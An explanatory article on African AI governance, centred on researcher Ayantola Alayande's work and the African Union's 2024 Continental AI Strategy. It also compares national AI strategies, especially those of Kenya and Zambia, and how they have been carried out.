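# Ayantola Alayande on African AI governance and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

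## Ayantola Alayande and the making of African Union technology policy

Ayantola Alayande is a researcher who studies how African governments make policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technologies. He works at the Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre with roots in South Africa, and is writing a doctorate at the University of Oxford. At the centre, he worked on the Continental AI Strategy of the African Union, an organisation of 55 African states. The Union's Executive Council, a body of ministers, endorsed the strategy in July 2024. Alayande has since co-written several studies of what individual countries have done about AI.

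AI governance is how people steer the development and use of AI, through means such as laws, strategies, technical standards and institutions. Much of Africa's AI governance so far has taken the form of strategies. Yilma and Wodajo (2026), in *Strategy as governance*, find that African policymakers have shown interest in AI mainly by adopting national and continental policy documents, which focus on how AI could help with long-standing social and economic problems. Alayande contributed to the continental strategy and has reviewed national ones, so his work is a convenient introduction to the subject.

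### Career

Alayande came to AI through public policy. He studied classics at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, public policy at the KDI School in South Korea, and African and international development at Edinburgh. He then worked in the Africa division of the market research company Kantar and as a consultant to Dataphyte, a Nigerian media research and data analysis organisation. At Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, he was a research assistant on a project about digital government in Britain and elsewhere. His page on the Bennett School of Public Policy's website, *Ayantola Alayande*, now lists him among its alumni.

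Alayande began working on AI in low- and middle-income countries in 2023, according to his University of Oxford student page, *Ayantola Alayande*. He started as a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank, and continued at GCG, which Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded in early 2024. GCG has a team of 13, and the Canadian and British governments fund its two flagship projects. One is the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research and training hub to which Alayande has contributed. The other is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks 138 jurisdictions, 41 of them African, by their commitment to responsible AI.

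It is hard to tell how much of the Continental AI Strategy is Alayande's work. The Global Center on AI Governance's staff profile, *Ayantola Alayande*, mentions his work on the strategy but does not specify his role, whereas the centre's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) names Adams as co-lead drafter. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Alayande as either the strategy's author or an outside critic of it.

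His doctorate, funded by Oxford's Clarendon scheme and Trinity College, examines a tension in African technology policy. Multilateral institutions want states to cooperate on AI, while states want digital sovereignty, the ability to decide for themselves how to control data, infrastructure and technology within their borders. Alayande asks how the institutions secure cooperation as the international order fragments, and how poorer countries balance cooperation against ambitions such as owning enough computing power or setting their own technical standards. He studies AI and data infrastructure projects in South Africa and India. He remains a researcher at GCG during his doctorate, and in 2025 the University of Cape Town made him an honorary lecturer.

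### Published work and what a byline shows

The earliest item on AI is "A New Research Agenda for African Generative AI", a three-page article published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Alayande wrote it with Adams, Michael Gastrow, Jerry John Kponyo and others. It called for an Africa-specific research programme on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request, which ChatGPT had made famous only about a year before. The models of 2023 are long out of date, so the article is now of interest as a starting point.

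In 2023 the Gates Foundation gave more than $7.5 million to 50 projects that tried out generative AI on social and economic problems in Africa, Asia and South America, and GCG led a network of experts who supported the projects. The report on that experience, with Alayande as third author, came out in May 2026. It examines whether the tools are useful and safe in poorer countries, what evidence there is of their usefulness, and what stands in the way of using them fairly.

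His writing on African Union policy begins in 2024, when he wrote "Africa Now Has a Continental AI Strategy: What's Next?" with Adams and a short guide to the Union's model law for start-up companies with Adeleke. His longest comparative work, *Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa* (Alayande, Segun and Junck, 2025), came out on 10 March 2025. It reviews the rules and plans of South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia for AI, internet connectivity and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). Three weeks later, the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* drew on that review for a wider public. The publications list in the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) names Selamawit Engida Abdella and Alayande, in that order, as the article's authors.

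Alayande also contributed to two larger group projects the same year. He was fifth of nine authors on *The State of AI in Africa*, a survey of the continent's AI sector, and ninth of 25 on *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the risks of AI. He was first author again on *Tech Justice in Africa*, a March 2026 study of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. It argues that lawmakers should start from the experience of the workers and communities who live with new technology.

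Nearly all of this is joint work. Alayande was willing to put his name to it, but the bylines don't show which arguments he proposed and which he accepted to reach agreement. When a text has 25 authors from more than a dozen institutions, his name on it may mean little more than that he broadly agreed with it.

The order of names is weak evidence of how much Alayande contributed to each text. The piece on what should follow the continental strategy lists him before Adams, although she heads the centre and comes first alphabetically, so he probably did most of the writing. The five-country report also lists him first, out of alphabetical order. "Abdella, Alayande" is alphabetical, so that order doesn't show who contributed more. A view that recurs in several of these texts, with different co-authors each time, is a better guide to his thinking than any single sentence in one of them.

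The pieces he wrote alone are better still. In an essay from November 2024, he discusses how to make research on AI policy more inclusive and collaborative. He also wrote a two-part essay in December 2025, "AI at the Frontier of the New Industrial Policy Turn: How Should Africa Respond?" Alayande had already written about industrial policy, a state's deliberate effort to build up particular industries, with the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, so the subject is clearly his own.

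The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, commissioned GCG's five-country report. Meta commissioned *The State of AI in Africa*, and Google paid for a set of data protection projects that included a training manual Alayande co-wrote. GCG's staff also help write the policies they study. Adeleke sat on the committee that developed Nigeria's AI strategy, and he, Adams and their colleague Mark Gaffley joined the working group for South Africa's. All three contributed to the report that assesses both countries. Their involvement gives them knowledge an outsider would lack, but also some reason to judge the strategies kindly. Neither settles whether a given finding is right, so readers should look for other evidence as well.

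### How the African Union makes technology policy

The Assembly, made up of the heads of state and government of the African Union's 55 members, makes the final decisions. The Executive Council, normally made up of foreign ministers, ranks below it and decides much of the Union's policy. The Commission, the Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafts documents, brings experts and ministers together and follows up on their decisions. A separate body, the African Union Development Agency, usually called AUDA-NEPAD, runs development programmes and advises member states. It grew out of the New Partnership for Africa's Development.

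The division of labour is less clear in practice, as with the AI strategy. In 2019, communications ministers meeting at Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt called for a working group on AI, but little more became public about it. In May 2022 it emerged that AUDA-NEPAD and a Union panel on emerging technologies were drafting a strategy, and it was unclear whether this was the ministers' process or a second one. The Executive Council endorsed a strategy in July 2024. AUDA-NEPAD then published a continental AI roadmap in February 2025 as a companion to the strategy, so government officials looking for the Union's position on AI have two documents to read.

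Neither document is legally binding. When the Executive Council endorses a strategy, ministers record a political agreement about goals, but states do not sign or ratify the text and can ignore it without breaking the law. The strategy takes effect only through domestication, in which a government turns it into a national plan, a budget and, where necessary, a law.

A convention, by contrast, is a treaty. A state signs it, obtains whatever approval its own constitution requires, and deposits an instrument of ratification with the Union. The convention enters into force once enough states have done this, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. It therefore creates real duties, but it may cover fewer states than a strategy, which can apply to the whole continent at once because agreeing to it commits a government to almost nothing.

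This may help to explain why the Union favours strategies. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. He argues that the Union uses AI policy to assert an African path for the technology, and to mobilise institutions behind it, before the material conditions to sustain it exist. Such documents are good evidence of ambition but poor evidence of what governments go on to do, which has to be studied in the countries themselves.

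The Continental AI Strategy also came late among the Union's digital instruments. The oldest of the main instruments, and the only treaty among them, is the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention after the city in Equatorial Guinea where the Union adopted it in 2014. It obliges the states that ratify it to legislate on electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. Ratification by fifteen states, little more than a quarter of the Union's members, was required for it to enter into force, which took nine years, until June 2023.

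The other two are policy documents without legal force. The Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020 to 2030 sets the goal of a single digital market across Africa by the end of the decade. The Data Policy Framework of 2022 advises states on how to govern data and move it safely between countries. AI systems depend on data and networks, so both documents covered much of the groundwork before the Union had an AI strategy.

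### Strategy, regulation, adoption and capacity

Arguments about African AI policy depend on four terms that writers often confuse. An *AI strategy* is a government or regional plan that sets goals and priorities for AI but does not by itself create legal duties. The oldest national strategy listed in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) is Mauritius's, from 2018. The Continental AI Strategy has a wider reach, but it is also a strategy in this sense.

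*AI regulation* means binding rules on AI that a public authority can enforce. In many African countries, the closest equivalent is data protection law, which applies to AI systems that handle personal information. South Africa has such a law and an Information Regulator to enforce it, and the training manual that Alayande co-wrote was a pilot for that office. But according to Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), many African countries have passed data protection laws but have yet to set up the bodies that should oversee them, or have set up bodies without the resources to act. Without enforcement, these laws do little more in practice than a strategy does.

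*Adoption* is the use of AI systems by governments, firms and people, wherever those systems were built. *Developing Ethical and Inclusive AI Governance Strategies for Africa's Digital Future* (Omotunde, 2024) describes how farmers in Kenya use PlantVillage Nuru to diagnose crop disease from images. Nuru relies on TensorFlow, a software library from Google. This hardly matters to the farmer, but it may matter a great deal to a minister who cares about digital sovereignty, since a country can adopt AI widely and still depend on foreign firms for the underlying technology.

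*Capacity* covers what a country needs to build, use or oversee AI: electricity, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and working institutions. In Kenya, for example, financial technology companies now build on data from M-Pesa, a service for sending and receiving money by mobile phone, and from the country's digital identity system, according to Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI*. M-Pesa began in 2007, long before most governments were considering AI. Capacity for AI can therefore come from projects unrelated to AI, which a count of national AI strategies does not measure.

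## What the Continental AI Strategy asks of African states

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has fifteen areas of action, which together cover regulation, adoption and capacity. Under the strategy, each member state should write a national AI strategy, and most of the money should come from African governments and firms.

### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

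At Sharm El Sheikh in 2019, the ministers called for a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a continent-wide training framework, and a think tank to recommend joint projects. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021, according to Yilma and Wodajo. AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency, also produced its own documents with a panel of technology experts, including *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, a white paper that is confusingly also labelled "Continental Strategy".

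The Commission drafted the strategy quickly once it had a mandate. In November 2023 the communications ministers approved a conceptual framework. The Executive Council endorsed it in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. In April the Commission held online consultations, open to all stakeholders, on AI's benefits and risks, African capabilities and cooperation. The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) was ready for validation by 9 May, and the Executive Council endorsed the final version in Accra on 18–19 July.

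Yilma and Wodajo call this process rushed and opaque, and link the hurry to the United Nations calendar. Governments were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation adopted that September. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the Commission, told the ministers in Accra that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks. The Council asked states to support the strategy at home and promote it abroad.

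Shilongo, writing with the African organisations Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, describes an open letter on responsible AI to African policymakers and the Union. The signatories, who wanted a say, were still waiting for a reply when the essay came out.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa’s New AI Strategy* (2024) credits the centre with a "pivotal role" in the strategy and describes Adams and Alayande as "deeply involved in the drafting and consultation process". The strategy's acknowledgements name about 50 people, from Commission departments, regional blocs and UN agencies, including Adams but not Alayande. Acknowledgements often leave out researchers who assist a lead drafter, so this doesn't refute the centre's account, but it means that the evidence for Alayande's role comes from his employer.

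### Aims, principles and dates

The strategy has five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. The main text lists governance as a sixth, which the summary includes under risks. Agriculture, health and education come first among the sectors that should benefit. Capabilities include electricity, broadband, computing power, data and skills. The African Union acknowledges that Africa had 1.8 per cent of the world's large data centres in 2023, and that data centres met only about a tenth of the continent's demand. The risks include biased data, lost jobs, disinformation, the misuse of indigenous knowledge and AI in weapons.

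Eight principles guide the Strategy. "Local first" means that AI should address African problems and draw on African talent. AI should also be people-centred, uphold human rights and dignity, advance peace and prosperity, include everyone and respect Africa's diversity, and meet standards of ethics and transparency. States should cooperate and integrate their approaches, and they should teach people the skills that AI demands. Most of these principles are compatible with almost any policy. The human rights principle is the firmest because it refers to existing law, above all the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

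The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, governments and the Union should set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and train staff. The Union should also create an advisory board on AI and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028, which leaves them three years at most. The strategy lists more than a hundred "associated actions", some for the Union and some for states, but hardly any have their own deadline and it doesn't give the cost of any of them.

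### One recommendation in a ministry's hands

One of those actions is to adopt public registers of AI systems. A register would list the systems in use in a country, the people each might affect, any incidents, and how to complain.

Suppose a communications ministry takes up this one line of the strategy. Its officials must first decide what counts as an AI system and whether the register covers banks' and employers' systems as well as the government's, since the strategy leaves both points open. They must then survey other ministries, some of which will have bought software from foreign suppliers without knowing whether it contains AI. A cabinet instruction might be enough to make government departments report, but private firms would probably comply only if the law required it. Somebody also has to check the entries and investigate complaints, so either the data protection authority needs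 more staff or parliament has to create a new office. The finance ministry must fund this work every year. A government with a working data protection authority could manage all this fairly soon, but one without could take years.

### Binding rules

For binding rules, the drafters start with laws that states already have or should have, listing nine kinds, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property. They ask states to enact and fully implement these laws, then consider whether amending them could address harms from AI. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori therefore expect data protection law to play a key role.

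Governments should next look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. New regulation should be "risk-based", which means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The African Union would draft model rules for states to adapt and help them set up independent bodies that enforce standards and give people redress.

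The strategy contains no proposal for a continental AI treaty, no list of forbidden uses and no penalties. Its most striking idea is a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. If the board had legal force, this would amount to a licensing regime. But the drafters don't explain who would have to apply, or what would happen to a company outside Africa that didn't.

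Yilma and Wodajo point out another ambiguity, in the strategy's use of "domestication". Domesticating a treaty normally means passing laws that give effect to it, but the strategy uses the term to mean writing and carrying out national AI strategies. They also object to the drafters' choice of the European Union's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as models. Canada had not enacted its bill, and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. Yilma and Wodajo think the text lacks a clear African vision and encourages states to copy from elsewhere.

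The Global Center on AI Governance was much more positive. On 27 August 2024 it announced an analysis of the strategy, probably the piece that Alayande wrote with Adams, and praised the strategy's "distinctly rights-driven, inclusive approach". It also named international partnerships and data governance as critical gaps. The strategy discusses both, so the criticism is presumably that it lacks detail. On data, for example, the strategy favours both privacy and more sharing across borders, but leaves the terms to a regional instrument that the Union has yet to write.

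The praise has some basis. The strategy cites the African Charter and a 2021 resolution of the continent's human rights commission that calls for human control over AI. Nanjala Nyabola, who wrote a critical article on African AI ethics that Yilma and Wodajo introduce, also thinks the strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction. But the centre helped write the strategy, which lists one of the centre's own projects, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, among the organisations that should help implement it. The centre therefore had more reason to praise the strategy than to point out its gaps, so its criticism deserves more weight.

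### Lessons from the science strategy

The Union adopted a similar ten-year strategy for science, technology and innovation in 2014, and Alayande and colleagues report four faults in it. The Union's review found that weak engagement in the design and the lack of a plan for domestication had held back uptake in member states. An outside critique from 2018 faulted the implementation plan for omitting a mid-term evaluation. The strategy was also short of money, and Research Professional News (2024) adds that it had no dedicated funding mechanism. Alayande and his co-authors summarise the AI strategy on the same page but don't check it for the same faults.

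The Continental AI Strategy is strongest on evaluation. It schedules a review for 2027 and proposes a readiness index and a public dashboard to show each country's progress.

The strategy's record on consultation is mixed. The April sessions were open to all, and officials from regional blocs and UN agencies sat on the task force. But the draft was ready for validation by 9 May, which left little time to consider the feedback.

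Domestication gets more attention than it did in 2014. The strategy gives member states "ultimate and critical responsibility" for it and acknowledges that they will need different kinds of help. But the drafters left the method to a five-year implementation plan that the Commission still had to write. African Alliance for Access to Data's *Data access essential for implementing AU’s Continental AI Strategy* comments on a draft of that plan and asks for more on access to data and open science. *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*, from Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, presents the plan as a way the Union is already helping states. The Union has gone further with the successor to its science strategy, publishing AUDA-NEPAD's *Implementation Plan for the Science, Technology and Innovation Strategy for Africa* (2025).

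The lack of a budget is the fault that the Continental AI Strategy repeats most plainly. It instead proposes a financing strategy, a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on finance before 2030. It also calls for African investment to lead, so that the resulting capabilities are sovereign, but concedes that the African private sector's contribution is insignificant.

### Ambition ahead of capacity

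Turobov thinks that the Union is deliberately adopting so large a programme with so little money, with the capacity to follow later. The 99 documents he examined present the lack of infrastructure as a reason to act. The Union acknowledges that about 590 million Africans have no electricity and that nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection. It nonetheless set a goal in 2020 of secure internet access for everyone by 2030, at six megabits a second or more. It takes the same approach to start-ups, holding that entrepreneurs must create jobs where the state can't create enough.

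Turobov doesn't assume that this works, and he warns that frameworks without enforcement or infrastructure can lead to confusion. Most of the 99 documents are general digital policies or communiqués, so they are better evidence of the Union's habits than of the AI strategy itself.

Yilma and Wodajo argue instead that the continental strategy was chiefly for use at the UN. They do not object to starting with a strategy. The European Commission published AI strategies in 2018, hinted in one at future legislation, and later produced the AI Act. But Yilma and Wodajo find no comparable path to law in the African text. They also doubt that the advocacy at the UN achieved much, because the Global Digital Compact's main results on AI were a scientific panel and a global dialogue, with little room for a distinctly African position.

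Both explanations could be true, since a document can rally officials at home and support diplomats abroad, and either would explain why the strategy lists many goals but no costs. Yilma and Wodajo have the stronger evidence, because Mahamat stated the diplomatic purpose in public, while Turobov infers a purpose from the wording of many texts.

### Delivery by late 2026

The largest promise since Accra came in April 2025, when almost every member state and the Union itself signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. The signatories backed an African scientific panel on AI. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in this idea, since UN members had already agreed to create an international panel. The declaration also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund of public, private and philanthropic money. A fund of that size would do much to repair the strategy's main weakness,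 but the $60 billion is a target, and signing the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to contribute.

The African Union (2025) reports that people from more than 40 African countries attended a high-level AI dialogue at a technology fair in Ethiopia.

National strategies are the clearest sign of progress. The Continental AI Strategy counted six countries with stand-alone strategies in July 2024. By June 2026, over a dozen had national AI policies of some kind, according to Yilma and Mutung'u's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). In November 2026, Gabon was finalising its own strategy, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026). That month, ministers of the East African Community, a regional bloc, had a joint draft before them, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). But Tech Labari's *State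 of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) counted about 34 countries with no AI policy or roadmap.

It is less clear how much of this the Union caused. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, presents national plans as the continental guidance put into action, but the dates are a reason for caution. Rwanda already had an AI policy in 2023, and the Global Center on AI Governance was using Nigeria's strategy as a case study within six weeks of the Accra meeting. Kenya's strategy, which covers 2025 to 2030, is more likely to have been influenced by the Union, though events in Nairobi may have mattered more.

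Turobov proposed the strategy's near-term targets as the decisive test and expected results by 2025, but under the Union's timetable the first phase runs until the end of 2026. As that date approaches, there is little public sign of the regional ethics board or the progress dashboard.

### Sovereignty and cooperation

Even with enough money, states would still have to work out how to keep control of their own data and technology while cooperating on AI, which is the central problem in Alayande's doctoral research. Under the strategy, states should manage their own data and AI while also taking part in regulated data flows across borders.

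The aims can conflict over computing power. Universities in most African countries have few powerful processors. International research networks could connect scientists to machines abroad, but the African Union notes that poor bandwidth and data sovereignty rules make this difficult. A government that keeps health records within its borders retains control of them but may leave its researchers with no computer able to analyse them. A shared African facility would reduce dependence on foreign providers, but one country would have to host it, and the others would have to trust that country with their data.

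Diplomacy involves a similar trade-off, since a common position gives 55 states more weight but limits what each can offer a foreign government or company in a separate deal. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, explains that the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 partly to involve countries with less AI capacity, whose influence had been limited. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* argues for collective steps to steer AI. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* adds that global rules won't be enough without national commitments, regional frameworks and strong state institutions.

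The Malabo Convention is a discouraging precedent. Yilma and Wodajo note that while the treaty was short of ratifications, governments passed their own laws modelled on European ones. AI might be different, because few African countries can afford the necessary computing power alone. It is unclear whether a government would accept common rules in return for a share of machines it couldn't buy itself, or who would enforce the agreement if that government later changed its mind.

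## How national AI strategies compare

The Continental AI Strategy leaves most of the work to national governments, so its effect depends heavily on what they were already doing. In March 2025 Alayande and colleagues reviewed the governments of South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia. Abdella and Alayande later looked more closely at the Kenyan and Zambian AI strategies in an article for the Global Center on AI Governance. Both texts describe governments that write policy readily but struggle to carry it out.

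### A review of five countries

Alayande and his co-authors chose the five countries for contrast. They count South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria among the continent's strongest digital economies, and Ghana and Zambia as much weaker ones. In 2019 Nigeria had 85 technology hubs, which give start-ups workspace and support, while Ghana had 25. But English is an official language in all five countries and none is in North Africa, so the findings may fit French-speaking or North African states less well. The sample also leaves out Egypt and Mauritius, which had AI strategies years earlier.

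For each country, the authors reviewed the data protection and cybersecurity laws, then the policies on connectivity, digital public infrastructure and AI. They also listed the main regulators, funders, companies and civil society groups, and finished with a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats).

A review of this kind can establish whether a policy exists and whether it overlaps with others, but not whether it changed anything for a nurse or a farmer. The authors acknowledge that frameworks "only reveal a portion of the overall reality". A SWOT analysis also doesn't weigh its entries against each other. The authors call Zambia's governance of new technology weak but praise its "rapid and strategic strides" towards digitisation, and the reader has to decide which matters more. They had to describe Zambia's AI strategy from news reports of the launch because the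 government had not yet published the text.

### Active governments, weak delivery

Nigeria had the fullest set of policies of the five. It had plans for 5G, cloud computing and blockchain, and 120 academics, officials and industry experts had contributed to its draft AI strategy of August 2024. But enforcement was weak, and the government had published no evaluation of its 2019 cloud policy, whose targets were due in 2024. It also wanted 95 per cent of Nigerians to be digitally literate by 2030, although broadband penetration was only about 42 per cent in January 2024.

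A South African presidential commission on new technologies reported in October 2020, but Alayande and colleagues found that few budgets or working examples had followed. On AI, the government had released only a discussion document, in April 2024, which collected examples from other countries but did not set out how South Africa would regulate. Alayande and colleagues also worried that enthusiasm for AI was crowding out other technologies.

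When Alayande and co-authors wrote, Kenya had no AI policy and relied on laws about data protection, cybercrime and consumer rights. They think these laws fit new technology poorly. Stronger enforcement would not always have helped, either. In 2021 the authorities used the cybercrime law to charge an activist, Edwin Mutemi Kiama, over a satirical image of the president.

Ghana is the clearest case of overlapping regulation. A company that runs a data centre there must comply with laws on business names, fire safety, building standards, renewable energy, cybersecurity and data protection, among others, and the regulators' responsibilities are not clearly divided. Ghana drafted an AI strategy in 2022, before the other four countries, but had not adopted it by March 2025. Its broadband policy dated from 2012.

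Zambia had the fewest policies, and the authors advise it to narrow its digital divide before developing policy in every area. In its one completed experiment, the country's securities regulator ran live tests with four firms in a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out new products under supervision.

In all five countries, women, rural people and poor urban communities had less access to technology. Digital identity schemes can make this worse. Nigeria had issued identity numbers to about 105 million people, roughly half the population, and some government programmes require one. A person in a remote village who can't register may lose a service that was available before it went digital.

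### The Kenyan and Zambian strategies

Kenya launched its AI strategy in March 2025, too late for the five-country review. Abdella and Alayande credit it with starting from a baseline. The government drew on an assessment of the country's AI readiness based on a UNESCO method, and examined likely problems such as job losses and unequal access. It consulted through interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and online surveys.

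They also like that some of the proposals have deadlines, such as the one to set up AI hubs inside special economic zones. An official can check whether a hub has opened on time, whereas a promise to "establish an AI fund", which they consider typical of other recommendations, specifies no amount or date.

Zambia's strategy, launched in November 2024, also followed an assessment of infrastructure and skills and a broad consultation. It assigns AI in public services to the Smart Zambia Institute, an existing government agency, and extends the telecommunications regulator's mandate to AI. It also proposes sector working groups, a centre of excellence and a National AI Council to advise the government. Abdella and Alayande regard the new bodies as positive steps for a country with little AI governance.

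They cite the Global Index on Responsible AI to show how far Kenya and Zambia had to go. The index has 57 indicators, and its scores run from 0 to 100. Kenya scored 4.68 for government actions, 8.67 for government frameworks such as laws and policies, and 8.79 overall. Zambia scored 2.60 for frameworks and ranked 92nd of 138 jurisdictions.

Ranks can mislead because most African scores are so low. Kenya ranked ninth on the continent with a score of 8.79. South Africa ranked first with 27.61, helped by a score of 68.53 for the work of non-state actors, but it scored only 3.26 for government frameworks, and Ghana scored 0.00 for them.

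The index also covers 2021 to 2023, before either strategy existed, so it can show the problem the strategies were meant to address but not whether they are working. It comes from the centre that published the article, so it isn't independent support for the article's claims.

Tech Labari gave Kenya a far better score in October 2025, 19 points out of 24, partly because Kenya had a strategy by then. The two indices also measure different things. Tech Labari's twelve criteria include budgets and foreign investment, where Kenya is strong, while the Global Index concentrates on human rights and responsible use. A government could therefore do well on one and badly on the other without either index being wrong.

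### Zambia's two-year timetable

Zambia's strategy attempts a lot in only two years, from 2024 to 2026. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) lists its priorities as skills, digital infrastructure, data, research, the use of AI in particular sectors and international collaboration.

*Zambia's National AI Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes the strategy's three phases. In the first 100 days, the government was to set up governance structures, launch pilot projects and form partnerships abroad. In the first year, it was to develop regulation, run AI literacy programmes and bring AI into education. In the second year, it was to spread AI across key sectors, improve digital infrastructure and strengthen compliance. Counted from the launch, these phases ended in about March 2025, November 2025 and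 November 2026.

The conditions that Alayande and colleagues describe make the dates look very hard to meet. Fewer than 12 per cent of rural households had any electricity, according to World Bank material from February 2024. Only 14.3 per cent of adults actively used the internet. Alayande and colleagues attribute this figure to the telecommunications regulator without dating it, but elsewhere they cite a 2022 survey by the regulator. They also cite a 2023 government policy document, which found that 39.4 per cent of schools had computers and that "only 5.9 percent of them" had internet access. If "them" means the schools with computers, only about 2.3 per cent of all schools were online.

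Network coverage was less of a problem, as 4G reached about 83 per cent of the population in 2023. But only 29.6 per cent of people with a mobile phone had a smartphone, and households that can't afford or charge a device get little use from coverage.

The strategy planned to bring AI into education within a year. To do this nationally, the government would have had to bring power, computers, internet connections and trained teachers to most of the country's schools. It could meet the deadline on paper by starting with the few schools that were already online, but those are probably mostly in towns, so a quick success would widen the gap that the strategy is supposed to narrow. Abdella and Alayande's complaint about unrealistic timelines generally seems right to me, because basic services take longer to provide than the strategy lasts.

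By late 2026, Zambia's technology ministry had begun a trial of Njila.ai, a careers tool for young people, according to Whitehead's *Zambia Pilots AI Career Guidance Platform to Link Vocational Training With Jobs* (2026). In November, Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute began training officials in subjects such as large language models, prompt engineering and the national strategy itself, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). Pilots and training are useful, but the timetable put them near the beginning. These came in the last weeks of the second year and fall well short of AI in use across key sectors.

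Tech Labari praised Zambia in October 2025 as a smaller economy that had made meaningful progress through early rollout. But Lusaka Times (2026) reported that a speaker, Dr Lamin, warned in June against mistaking a strategy for institutional readiness. Zambia has done more than the many African countries with no AI plan, but much less than it said it would. It is now a pilot country for a revised version of UNESCO's readiness assessment, which could give its next strategy a more realistic starting point.

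### What the strategies leave out

Abdella and Alayande criticize Zambia in particular on timing. Their other objections apply to both strategies and, they argue, to many other African plans.

They want stronger regulation where mistakes can do most harm, as in health and education, but they doubt that governments will enforce new rules because governments have struggled to enforce data protection law. Suppose a Zambian hospital uses software to decide which patients to see first. Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means, but a patient would have to know that software had made the decision, and a regulator would need staff who could investigate it. According to the five-country review, Zambian privacy law also deals inadequately with access to health records and patient confidentiality.

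The strategies also promise inclusion but don't specify how the gains would be shared. Mining is one of Zambia's priority sectors, and KoBold Metals has used AI to look for minerals and found large copper deposits there. If AI makes mining more profitable, people who live near the mines won't automatically benefit. A government could earmark part of the revenue for them or require companies to train and hire locally, but it would have to specify its chosen method in writing.

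Abdella and Alayande find the plans vague about what each country would do on global governance. Kenya wants to be a regional leader in AI, but its strategy gives it no specific part in safety research or in setting norms for advanced systems. News Ghana's *Africa Must Coordinate or Risk Becoming an AI Rule-Taker* (2026) reports a similar concern from Jannie Zaaiman, who heads a confederation of African technology associations. Zaaiman expects African countries to adopt standards written by others unless they coordinate their position.

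Foreign influence is harder to judge. The Tony Blair Institute gave Zambia technical help with its strategy, and Finland and an American aid programme contributed. Germany's development agency and UNESCO supported Kenya's strategy. Abdella and Alayande ask whose priorities such partners bring, but praise both governments for using international expertise. These views are compatible because outside advice can be valuable and still reflect the adviser's interests.

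Huawei built three national data centres in Zambia with its own equipment. Alayande and colleagues cite earlier research which reported that little knowledge was transferred and that technical documents were mostly in Mandarin. Huawei is now also teaching officials about AI data centres, a market in which it sells equipment. This doesn't prove that Huawei shaped Zambia's policy, and Zambian officials are alert to the risk. *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they attached conditions in talks about infrastructure, skills and local applications. The researchers also have foreign backers, including Denmark's embassy in Washington, which supported the five-country review.

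Both strategies mention sustainability, but neither deals with the energy and natural resources that powerful AI systems may require. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have pledged $1 billion for a project that includes a data centre run on geothermal power. Even with a clean source, the government has to decide how to divide electricity between computing, homes and factories. South Africa's 2024 policy on data and cloud computing goes further, noting that cooling systems use vast amounts of water and suggesting that data centre operators should provide their own water and electricity.

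Abdella and Alayande's last main worry is that consultation reaches only a small elite. They support this with unspecified "expert discussions", which is thin evidence, and Kenya's town hall meetings count against the claim. But the number of meetings a government holds is a poor measure of who was able to take part. Online surveys can't reach people who are offline, and few people can comment usefully on a technology that nobody has explained to them.

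### Where the strategies stand in late 2026

Tech Labari reports that Kenya has since committed 152 billion shillings, about $1.1 billion, by 2030, mainly for infrastructure. In October 2025, however, its AI bill was still a draft, and its strategy lacked clear arrangements for reporting progress. Nigeria was developing language models and expanding technology hubs, but its strategy had no dedicated funding or legal basis.

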